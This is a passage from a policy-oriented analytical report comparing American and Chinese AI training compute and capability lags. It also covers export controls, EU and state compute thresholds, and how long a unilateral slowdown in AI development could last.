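| Chips, in millions of H100-equivalents | 100 (70–140) | 6 (4–12) | 9–19 | 7–20 |
| Leader's share of the chips | 12% (10–25%) | 20% (10–67%) | 11–28 | 4–27 |
| Share of the leader's chips in the run | 15% (10–30%) | 15% (10–30%) | 9–27 | 7–20 |
| Length of the run | 140 days (100–225) | 140 days (100–225) | 10–21 | 8–19 |
| Utilisation | 40% (30–50%) | 30% (20–40%) | 10–17 | 10–20 |

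The leading Chinese developer's share of the country's chips affects the result most, changing it by a factor of almost seven. No other input changes it by more than a factor of three. The share matters this much only because we allow for a possible national project. If no Chinese developer could get more than 30 per cent of the chips, the share would change the result by a factor of three, and the size of China's chip stock would matter just as much.

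If every range is a 90 per cent interval and the errors are independent, the overall range is roughly 2 to 60. The true range is probably somewhat narrower because the inputs are linked. For example, a Chinese developer with fewer chips has more reason to put a large share of them into one long run.

The same method, applied to chip stocks at the end of 2025, gives a ratio of about 7, half the ratio of 14 between the largest known runs. If the known Chinese runs fall short of the method's estimate by the same factor in 2028, the ratio will be closer to 27 than to 13.

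### What could narrow the gap

According to the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), China has about 3,400 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity, two and a half times the American total, and added 370 gigawatts in 2024. The article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

Electricity supply is a serious problem for the projection above. Even with Nvidia's GB200 chips, 100 million H100-equivalents would need over 80 gigawatts, and Epoch AI cites estimates of only about 50 gigawatts for AI in the United States in 2030. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. They should therefore need much less power for the same work, though manufacturers' claims tend to describe the best case. If the United States could power only half of the projected chips, the ratio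 would fall from 13 to 7. American companies could build more data centres abroad, which would protect their lead if chips are counted by the owner's headquarters, but not if they are counted by location. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power through 2028. It thinks that China's advantage in electricity will matter more in the 2030s, and until then China has more electricity than its chips can use.

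**Domestic chips.** TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic products will take nearly 90 per cent of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. That would bring China closer to self-sufficiency, but the share can rise because imports fall, even if domestic production does not grow. China's strength in manufacturing is a better reason to expect it to catch up. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States alone cannot match China's scale, because China has a protected home market and vast production capacity.

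Analysts disagree about how export controls affect China's chip supply. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own faster. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency either way and that its factories can't meet domestic demand, so American chips would add to Chinese supply without replacing any of it. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 doesn't fully fit either argument, because it held back American chips to protect its own industry even though its companies were short of compute.

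China's domestic chip production could start to close the gap with Nvidia after 2028, even if the gap widens until then. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from about 1 million in 2028. Its output would grow 3.5-fold to 4.2-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold for Nvidia between 2026 and 2028. If Nvidia kept up that pace, the ratio of its output to Huawei's would fall by 40 to 50 per cent a year. This case requires Chinese memory makers to do much better than analysts expect.

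The Chinese run in the projection would use 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have only 141,000 in early 2028, so a developer would need a larger site or several linked ones. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by Introl, which sells data-centre services, describes a Chinese network that connects 40 cities and is supposed to reach 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. The post gives no evidence that anyone has trained a large model this way. If this worked, Chinese developers could use scattered chips for one run, but they would still have to get control of those chips.

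TSMC makes the processors for nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so a war or blockade could stop growth in American computing capacity while Huawei continued to produce chips with SMIC. If deliveries from Taiwan ended at the start of 2027, the United States would have about 40 million H100-equivalents in 2028 instead of 100 million, and China would have perhaps 5.5 million. With the other inputs unchanged, the ratio would be about 6.

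Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a Taiwan shock and a decoupling of the two economies. The estimate therefore covers exposure across industries, not the supply of AI chips in particular. China could lose more economically and still gain ground in training compute, at least until the damage reached its chip makers or the budgets of its AI companies.

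### How many organisations will stay near the record?

Epoch AI's report on compute thresholds comes with an interactive tool that projects how many notable models (those that are, for example, state of the art or highly cited) will exceed a given training compute threshold. The tool first projects the compute of each year's largest training run. It then distributes that year's other models below it, following the pattern from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

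Its scenarios differ in three inputs: investment in the largest cluster, the total number of notable models a year, and the number of models with more than a tenth of the record compute. The first four rows of the table are Epoch AI's. The last two are based on the assumptions that cost is proportional to size and that each developer near the record releases two models a year with more than a tenth of the record compute, about the number per developer on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

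| 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released that year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the record | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP so far | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Organisations near the record | 1 or 2 | 5 or 6 | 28 |
| Cost of a cluster a tenth the size | $3 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |

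In the median scenario for 2030, only about half a dozen organisations are within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Hundreds of models are above 10^26 FLOP, but that amount of compute is ordinary by then. A newcomer would need around $20 billion of hardware to join the half dozen, though it could rent the chips.

The aggressive scenario is hard to believe. Training all its models would take about 700 gigawatts, while most projections put AI's total power demand in 2030 at around 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI itself calls the scenario plausible but unlikely. The number of models near the record is also an uncertain input in every scenario, because its historical trend is unclear.

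The conservative scenario assumes that investment in the largest cluster stops growing and that only one or two developers keep up with it. These assumptions may conflict, because a plateau would give others time to catch up, unless the disappointment that caused it also scared off their investors. The record for the largest training run last went unbroken for 14 months, up to February 2025, and eight newcomers came within a factor of ten of it in that time. Forecasters who expect spending to stall should therefore consider predicting more than three models near the record.

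## Capability comparisons as a check on compute comparisons

If the largest American training run uses 14 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, American models should also perform better. They do, but China's lag in measured performance (its capability lag) is much shorter than its compute lag.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so one point corresponds to a little under a month of progress.

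To find how far China lags behind the United States on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and looks for the last day when the best American score was no more than one point higher. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. In December 2025 no Chinese model had yet overtaken OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was eight months.

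The table gives scores and training compute for some of the models behind these figures.

| Model | Country | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5×10^25 | 145.3 |
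| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 145.1 |

In mid-December 2025, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 Thinking were both eight months behind in capability. In training compute they were 33 months behind, because GPT-4 had used more than either in March 2023. (The lag between the two countries' record runs was shorter, at about two years.)

Compute is a poor guide to the scores in this table. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored no higher. The scores are also less precise than they look. The uncertainty interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a range equal to nearly a year of progress at the frontier.

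### Readings from 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. By its estimates, if DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, has about a 93 per cent chance.

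*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It put two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

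GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both did worse in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on this test must have been more than seven months.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, and says they do not predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump that two American models made in April 2026. A test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 later in July illustrates both warnings. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 had just beaten the leading American models at designing web pages and other user interfaces. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 could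 not run its own code on the target in any of 41 software-exploitation tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

Rankings also change quickly. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, another combination of benchmarks. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

A capability gap can look different in points than in months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight points. Nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight, so this is also a rough guide to China's lag. But at 14 points a year, eight points should take about seven months. The two measures differ because the leader advances in jumps. A new record immediately widens the gap in points, while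 the gap in months grows only as time passes. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each side and compare the trends.

Percentage gaps are a worse measure than either, because they don't correspond to a fixed number of months and they shrink when a test becomes too easy. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence on one benchmark, and Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's annual AI Index. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on a mathematics test where GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

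| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |

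Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware predicted in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the general lag would grow to as much as nine months, citing the new limits on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation. Part of its evidence is a comparison of cyber capabilities, which it treats as a comparison of general capabilities.

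### How efficiency shortens the lag

Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given performance. Suppose the leader has just trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and the follower can only afford 10^25. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1 years, and the follower can then match the leader's old model. If it falls tenfold a year, the follower needs one year. (Both rates are illustrative.)

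In this example the follower never gets any more chips. To predict the lag that Epoch AI measures, one must also allow for growth in the leader's runs. Let the leader's largest run, now A, grow by a factor of g a year, and let the compute needed for a fixed capability fall by a factor of f a year. The leader's model of L years ago took A/g^L, and matching it today takes only A/(g^L × f^L). A follower with A/R can therefore match it if:

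(g × f)^L = R

L = ln(R) / ln(g × f)

Without f, this is the formula for the compute lag. The table uses a compute ratio of 10 and fivefold annual growth in the leader's runs.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Follower's wait if its compute stays fixed | Compute lag | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 17 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 17 months | 7 months |

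The capability lag is shorter than the compute lag even if the follower has no method that the leader lacks. This requires the follower to learn improved methods as soon as the leader does, which is optimistic. The formula also treats the leader's largest model as its best, which was not true of Grok 3.

The record runs in January 2026 differed by a ratio of 14, for which the formula gives a capability lag of 12 months at the threefold rate and eight months at the tenfold rate. The measured lag was about eight months. If the threefold rate is right, Chinese developers must have made up a further factor of about 2.3 some other way.

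Two comparisons suggest that the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling fast. Eleven months after OpenAI's o1, Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher with about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses o1 used. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 after eight months with a seventh of GPT-5's estimated compute, equivalent to a nearly 19-fold fall in a year. If DeepSeek used as much compute after pretraining as during it, the annual fall is nearly sevenfold. The compute figures for the American models are speculative, and the comparisons include everything the Chinese developers did to catch up, not just better algorithms.

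### Three ways to catch up with less compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three options for a developer with little compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models. An option narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap remains tenfold.

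A shortage of compute can encourage invention. DeepSeek has devised several efficient methods, and a risky idea that fails wastes less compute in a small run. But testing ideas takes compute, and Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to experiment. Some inventions, such as the transformer, also save more compute in larger runs. Epoch AI thinks that developers with more compute probably innovate faster, and notes that OpenAI and Google produced many of the main advances.

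Copying an advance is easier than making it first. Within seven months of Google DeepMind announcing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to its accuracy using roughly half the compute. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1. But a copier still has to work out the details and train a model, and if training takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

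Training on a leader's output, or distillation, favours the follower most clearly. About 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to pass on much of its ability to smaller models. The results varied with the size of the smaller model and with the test:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics contest) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
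| Distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation in these experiments saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA, and orders of magnitude on another mathematics test. It distrusts such large savings because they depend so much on the benchmark. It guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold compute gap. A saving of that size would easily cover the missing factor of 2.3.

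The leader can limit distillation by keeping its best models private or choosing its customers. Followers that use distillation also still need to do their own reinforcement learning, which is taking up more compute. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that all training after pretraining used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will use 55 per cent by late 2026. If that is right, the share of the work that followers can most easily copy is shrinking. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse on cyber tasks than expected from its general rankings.

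### Benchmark scores and unreported compute

Developers can also shorten the measured lag by concentrating on well-known tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI found a lag of eight months using a list of tests that it had fixed in advance, some of which are not public. Choosing which scores to publish can produce this kind of difference even if DeepSeek did not train for particular tests.

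Many laboratories, including American ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. The practice therefore makes the Chinese lag look shorter only if Chinese developers benefit from it more. Interconnects thinks GLM-5.3 is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than the leading American models, which would be consistent with a larger benefit. Still, Chinese models have become more useful in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

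Even CAISI's estimate of the capability lag, eight months, is far shorter than the compute lag, so a focus on benchmarks can explain only part of the difference.

Unreported compute probably explains less. Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight model, so anyone can count its parameters. Moonshot would have had to use roughly ten times as much data as its published figures imply for the model's pretraining compute to reach the 4×10^25 FLOP guessed for o1. A developer could more easily leave reinforcement learning out of its reported compute, but even if that doubled the total, the model would have used only a fifth of the compute guessed for o1. Large amounts of hidden compute are more plausible for closed models such as Qwen3-Max.

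### Which comparison misleads?

One reading is that compute comparisons overstate the gap between the United States and China. Users care what a model can do, and Chinese models can do roughly what American ones could seven months earlier. The record runs also exaggerate the American advantage because, according to Epoch AI, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the estimated compute.

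Benchmarks could instead understate the gap. They test a finished model one task at a time, so they don't measure how many experiments a developer can run for its next model or how many users it can serve. If a follower's model is as good as the leader's and needs as much compute to run, a follower with a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies. More copies may soon also mean faster research. Epoch AI says the help AI systems give their developers' research is perhaps noticeable today and could later widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

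Chinese models are often cheaper to run, which offsets some of this disadvantage. At the developers' list prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far in the attack as Opus 4.5, and prices are only a rough guide to how many chips a model needs.

Both readings can be right. The capability lag better predicts how well the next Chinese model will perform, while the compute ratio is more useful for estimating how many people its developer can serve and how many experiments it can run.

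If the second reading is right, the American advantage in experiments should eventually lengthen the capability lag. Up to the end of 2025 there was no clear sign of this, although the ratio between the largest runs had grown. Epoch AI suspects that the gap in total compute, including experiments, had hardly changed, which would explain the steady lag. In late November 2026, the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. The American compute advantage may be starting to widen the capability gap, but Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, and American developers had made distillation harder at about the same time.

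## How governance decisions use compute comparisons

Governments use compute figures to decide which developers to regulate, which chips to allow companies to export, and how much time they can spend on safety. These decisions depend on different estimates, so an error that doesn't affect one decision can reverse another.

### Legal thresholds in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has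 been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

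Two American states have set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to use the same two tests.

The table shows how many developers have an estimated run above each threshold. It combines Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with later estimates for Alibaba and xAI. The last row also includes OpenAI, because even the lowest illustrative figure for GPT-6 Astra was 2.6×10^26 FLOP.

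| Threshold (FLOP) | American developers | Chinese developers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 7 | 4 | 2 (Mistral and Aramco) |
| 3×10^25 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10^26 (California and New York) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are minimums because several large developers publish too little for an estimate. Google, for example, probably belongs in the last row. But the European rules apply only to models on the EU market, and the Arabic-language news site Arab 48 reports that models on sale before August 2025 have a transitional period. Some of the 13 developers in the first row may therefore have no duties yet.

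Errors in compute estimates matter most for models close to a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took at least 9.4×10^24 FLOP to pretrain, and that minimum is only 6 per cent below the European threshold of 10^25. Its total including later training is very probably above the threshold, because DeepSeek-R1's additional training added 18 per cent to DeepSeek-V3's total. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 FLOP, so that model could be on either side of the higher threshold of 10^26.

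A regulator can ask developers directly instead of relying on outside estimates. On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which developers are legally required to answer. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab 48. Outside estimates mainly help a regulator decide whom to ask and notice when an answer looks implausible.

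### Thresholds age in both directions

The European threshold was about half the record for training compute when GPT-4 came out in 2023, and it is now a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so, even though tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

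Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt Mistral, but also every Chinese developer with a known compute estimate. Judging by public figures, European safety rules would then apply only to American companies. A threshold of 3×10^25 FLOP would exempt the same developers except Zhipu AI, whose estimate is based on benchmark scores.

Even the higher threshold would soon fall behind the largest runs. If those runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, a threshold has to rise tenfold every 18 months to stay at the same fraction of the record. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Only three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) have published estimates above that level, so either the projection was too high or most of the models it predicted have no published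 estimate.

Lawmakers could set the threshold as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, such as one-fiftieth, but nobody outside OpenAI knows that figure. The illustrative figures for Astra would put such a threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 6×10^25 FLOP, and a developer could not tell in advance whether its next model would exceed it. A fixed threshold becomes outdated, but developers can plan around it.

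There is also a case for lowering the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can do what would have taken 2.7×10^26 in 2023. Someone who thought GPT-4 was powerful enough to regulate in 2023 should be more worried by a model trained with the same compute today. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons for changing the threshold and does not limit changes to increases. Choosing between this argument and France and Germany's means weighing danger against the burden on companies, which better compute estimates cannot settle.

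Critics go further and say that compute is the wrong thing to measure. *Neu*, from the German trade publication Digital Magazin, objects that an efficient model below the threshold can be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it. This is possible, since DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 with a fraction of GPT-5's estimated training compute.

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, while dangerous capabilities show up only when somebody tests the finished model. A threshold can therefore trigger testing, which is mostly how the European presumption works. It is a poor measure of danger, and a regulator who used it as one would miss small, capable models from efficient developers.

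### What export controls are for, and what they have done

The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The official aim was to keep the chips out of Chinese military and weapons programmes. Many supporters also want to preserve the American lead in AI generally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a third possible benefit. If strong export controls and very good cybersecurity kept advanced AI development inside the United States, the American government could regulate it, at least for a while, without needing an agreement with anyone else.

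US export rules are now looser for chip sales to China than they were in 2025, but stricter for rentals. Nvidia may sell China a limited number of H200s, but not its faster Blackwell chips. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. The American limit on sales currently has little effect because Beijing restricts imports.

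The gap in training compute has widened since the controls began, but that doesn't show the controls widened it. The trend Epoch AI fitted for China, growth of 2.9-fold a year, starts in October 2021, a year before the first controls. Until the rules changed in October 2023, Nvidia could sell China the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. Before then, the controls can hardly have limited the size of Chinese runs.

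After that, the timing fits the export controls better. The largest known Chinese run dates from August 2024, and Chinese companies would by then have been affected by the loss of the H800. But they were also spending only a quarter as much on chips as American companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions raised the price of compute by about 60 per cent. If Chinese runs would have been 60 per cent larger without the controls, the ratio between the record American and Chinese runs at the start of 2026 would have been 9 instead of 14. On this rough estimate, the controls explain some of the gap, but less than the difference in spending does.

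The effect could be larger than the price suggests, because smuggled chips are hard to assemble into a large cluster. The controls probably widened the gap, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

An official deciding on H200 sales to China needs an estimate of how many more chips China would end up with. The ratio between the largest US and Chinese training runs is not much help. Sales of 2 million H200s would roughly double China's stock if it were 1.9 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025. If the Institute for Progress is right that China now owns or rents 4.6 million, the same sales would add 43 per cent. The estimated effect of a legal sale therefore depends heavily on uncertain counts of smuggled and rented chips.

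Enforcing export controls on chips is cheap compared with what is at stake. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the Bureau of Industry and Security has about $50 million a year for this work, enough to buy 1,250 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each.

### A cap on training compute

A government could also limit the size of training runs directly. One draft forecasting question from 2023 is about how much the United States would lose by doing so. Forecasters would assume that the American government introduces a compute cap in 2025, then compare the largest models of 2030 with those in a world without the cap. Sizes are in orders of magnitude, so a model trained with 10^27 FLOP counts as 27.

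Let X1 and Y1 be the largest American and Chinese models with the cap, and X2 and Y2 the largest without it. The answer is:

(X1 − Y1) − (X2 − Y2)

The first bracket is the American lead with the cap and the second is the lead without it. The question describes the answer as the lead that the United States loses, but this formula gives a loss as a negative number, so forecasters could easily get the sign wrong.

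This report's central projection for 2028 can serve as an example, although the question is about 2030. Without a cap, the largest American run is 8.6×10^27 FLOP (27.9 on a log10 scale) and the largest Chinese run is 6.5×10^26 (26.8), a lead of 1.1 orders of magnitude. Now suppose the United States had capped its runs at 10^27 FLOP.

| What happens in China | Lead without cap | Lead with cap | Answer | Position under the cap |
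|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese runs are as projected | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.9 | US ahead by a factor of 1.5 |
| Chinese runs are three times the projection, with or without the cap | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 | China ahead by a factor of 2 |
| The cap halves Chinese runs | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | US ahead by a factor of 3 |
| The cap doubles Chinese runs | 1.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 | China ahead by a factor of 1.3 |

The first two answers are identical even though the United States leads in one case and trails in the other. If China doesn't react to the cap, its runs cancel out of the formula, and the answer is the reduction in American runs. The question is therefore useful for measuring how much a cap would weaken the United States' position relative to China, but not for determining whether the United States would still be ahead afterwards. For that, a government needs an estimate of the largest Chinese runs, which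 is the number outsiders know least about.

The answer also depends on how China would react. Chinese developers might slow down if they had less to copy or if Beijing adopted its own cap. They might speed up if American companies sold or rented out the chips they no longer needed, or if Beijing saw a chance to take the lead. Nobody could observe the answer, because only one of the two scenarios will happen. The question's drafters thought it worked better as an estimation exercise than as a forecasting question.

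### What ordinary safety rules cost

A cap is much more drastic than the safety laws that American states have actually passed. The blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025 that such laws are too cheap to affect the race with China. His argument goes as follows:

1. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, worth one to two years.
2. The main bills ask large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic capabilities and tell the government about dangerous results.
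3. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. OpenAI might spend $25 million, against perhaps $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6.
4. That is about a thousandth of the cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 per cent.
5. Future demands, such as outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1 per cent. A tenfold lead would then shrink to about 9.8-fold.

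He contrasts this with chip exports. The Institute for Progress projects that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China without chip smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much if it sold China advanced chips.

The tenfold lead is a reasonable round number, between the ratios of about 7 in chips and 14 in record runs. Alexander's training cost looks far too high, though he may have been thinking of the cost of a whole data centre. If Astra took 7.8×10^26 FLOP, renting the chips at $2 to $3 per H100-hour would have cost roughly $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion. Testing for $25 million would then be about 2 per cent of the cost of the run, and a total of $250 million would be about 20 per cent.

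That error doesn't make the opposing view right. If safety rules made training 20 per cent more expensive, a tenfold lead would shrink to 8.3-fold. American runs are growing 4.6-fold a year, so the lead would shorten by about six weeks, or by five days on Alexander's own figures.

Regulatory delays are a more serious problem than regulatory costs. A rule that put American developers three months behind schedule would affect the record for the largest training run as much as making their runs a third smaller. None of the laws Alexander discusses requires a wait that long, but a future law that made developers get approval before training might. His conclusion holds for the rules he had in mind, but it becomes weaker as rules cause longer delays.

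Some rules could even strengthen the American lead. Alexander points out that SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and that location checks on chips would make smuggling them harder.

### How long a pause could last

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants outside evaluators and a waiver from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety. Whether the United States could slow down alone to gain one or two years without losing its lead depends on which measure of its rivals' lag one uses.

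The United States seems to have plenty of time before China catches up if its lead is measured by training compute, but much less if it is measured by capability. If American runs stopped growing at 5×10^26 FLOP and the Chinese record grew 2.9-fold a year from 3.6×10^25, China would need about 30 months to draw level. In measured capability, Chinese models have mostly been about seven or eight months behind.

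This limit also applies to a partial slowdown. If American developers stopped completely, China would catch up after eight months at its present pace. If they halved their pace, China would need 16 months, but American developers would make eight months of progress in that time instead of 16, so the slowdown would again have gained eight months. At any reduced pace, a leader that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead, and after that it falls behind.

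The capability lag is the better guide to how long the United States could slow down alone, because the fear is that China will have the more capable models. But it probably understates the time available, because Chinese developers would make slower progress with less American work to copy. The United States would also still have its advantage in chips after the slowdown, so its developers could pull ahead again. Eight months to a year seems a reasonable estimate, and two years looks optimistic.

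A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation. The US and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue in September 2026, the same month as Amodei's call, but a dialogue falls far short of an agreement to limit training. Most groups campaigning for a pause want an international one. Even Pause AI, which Alexander describes as the most extreme of them, asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

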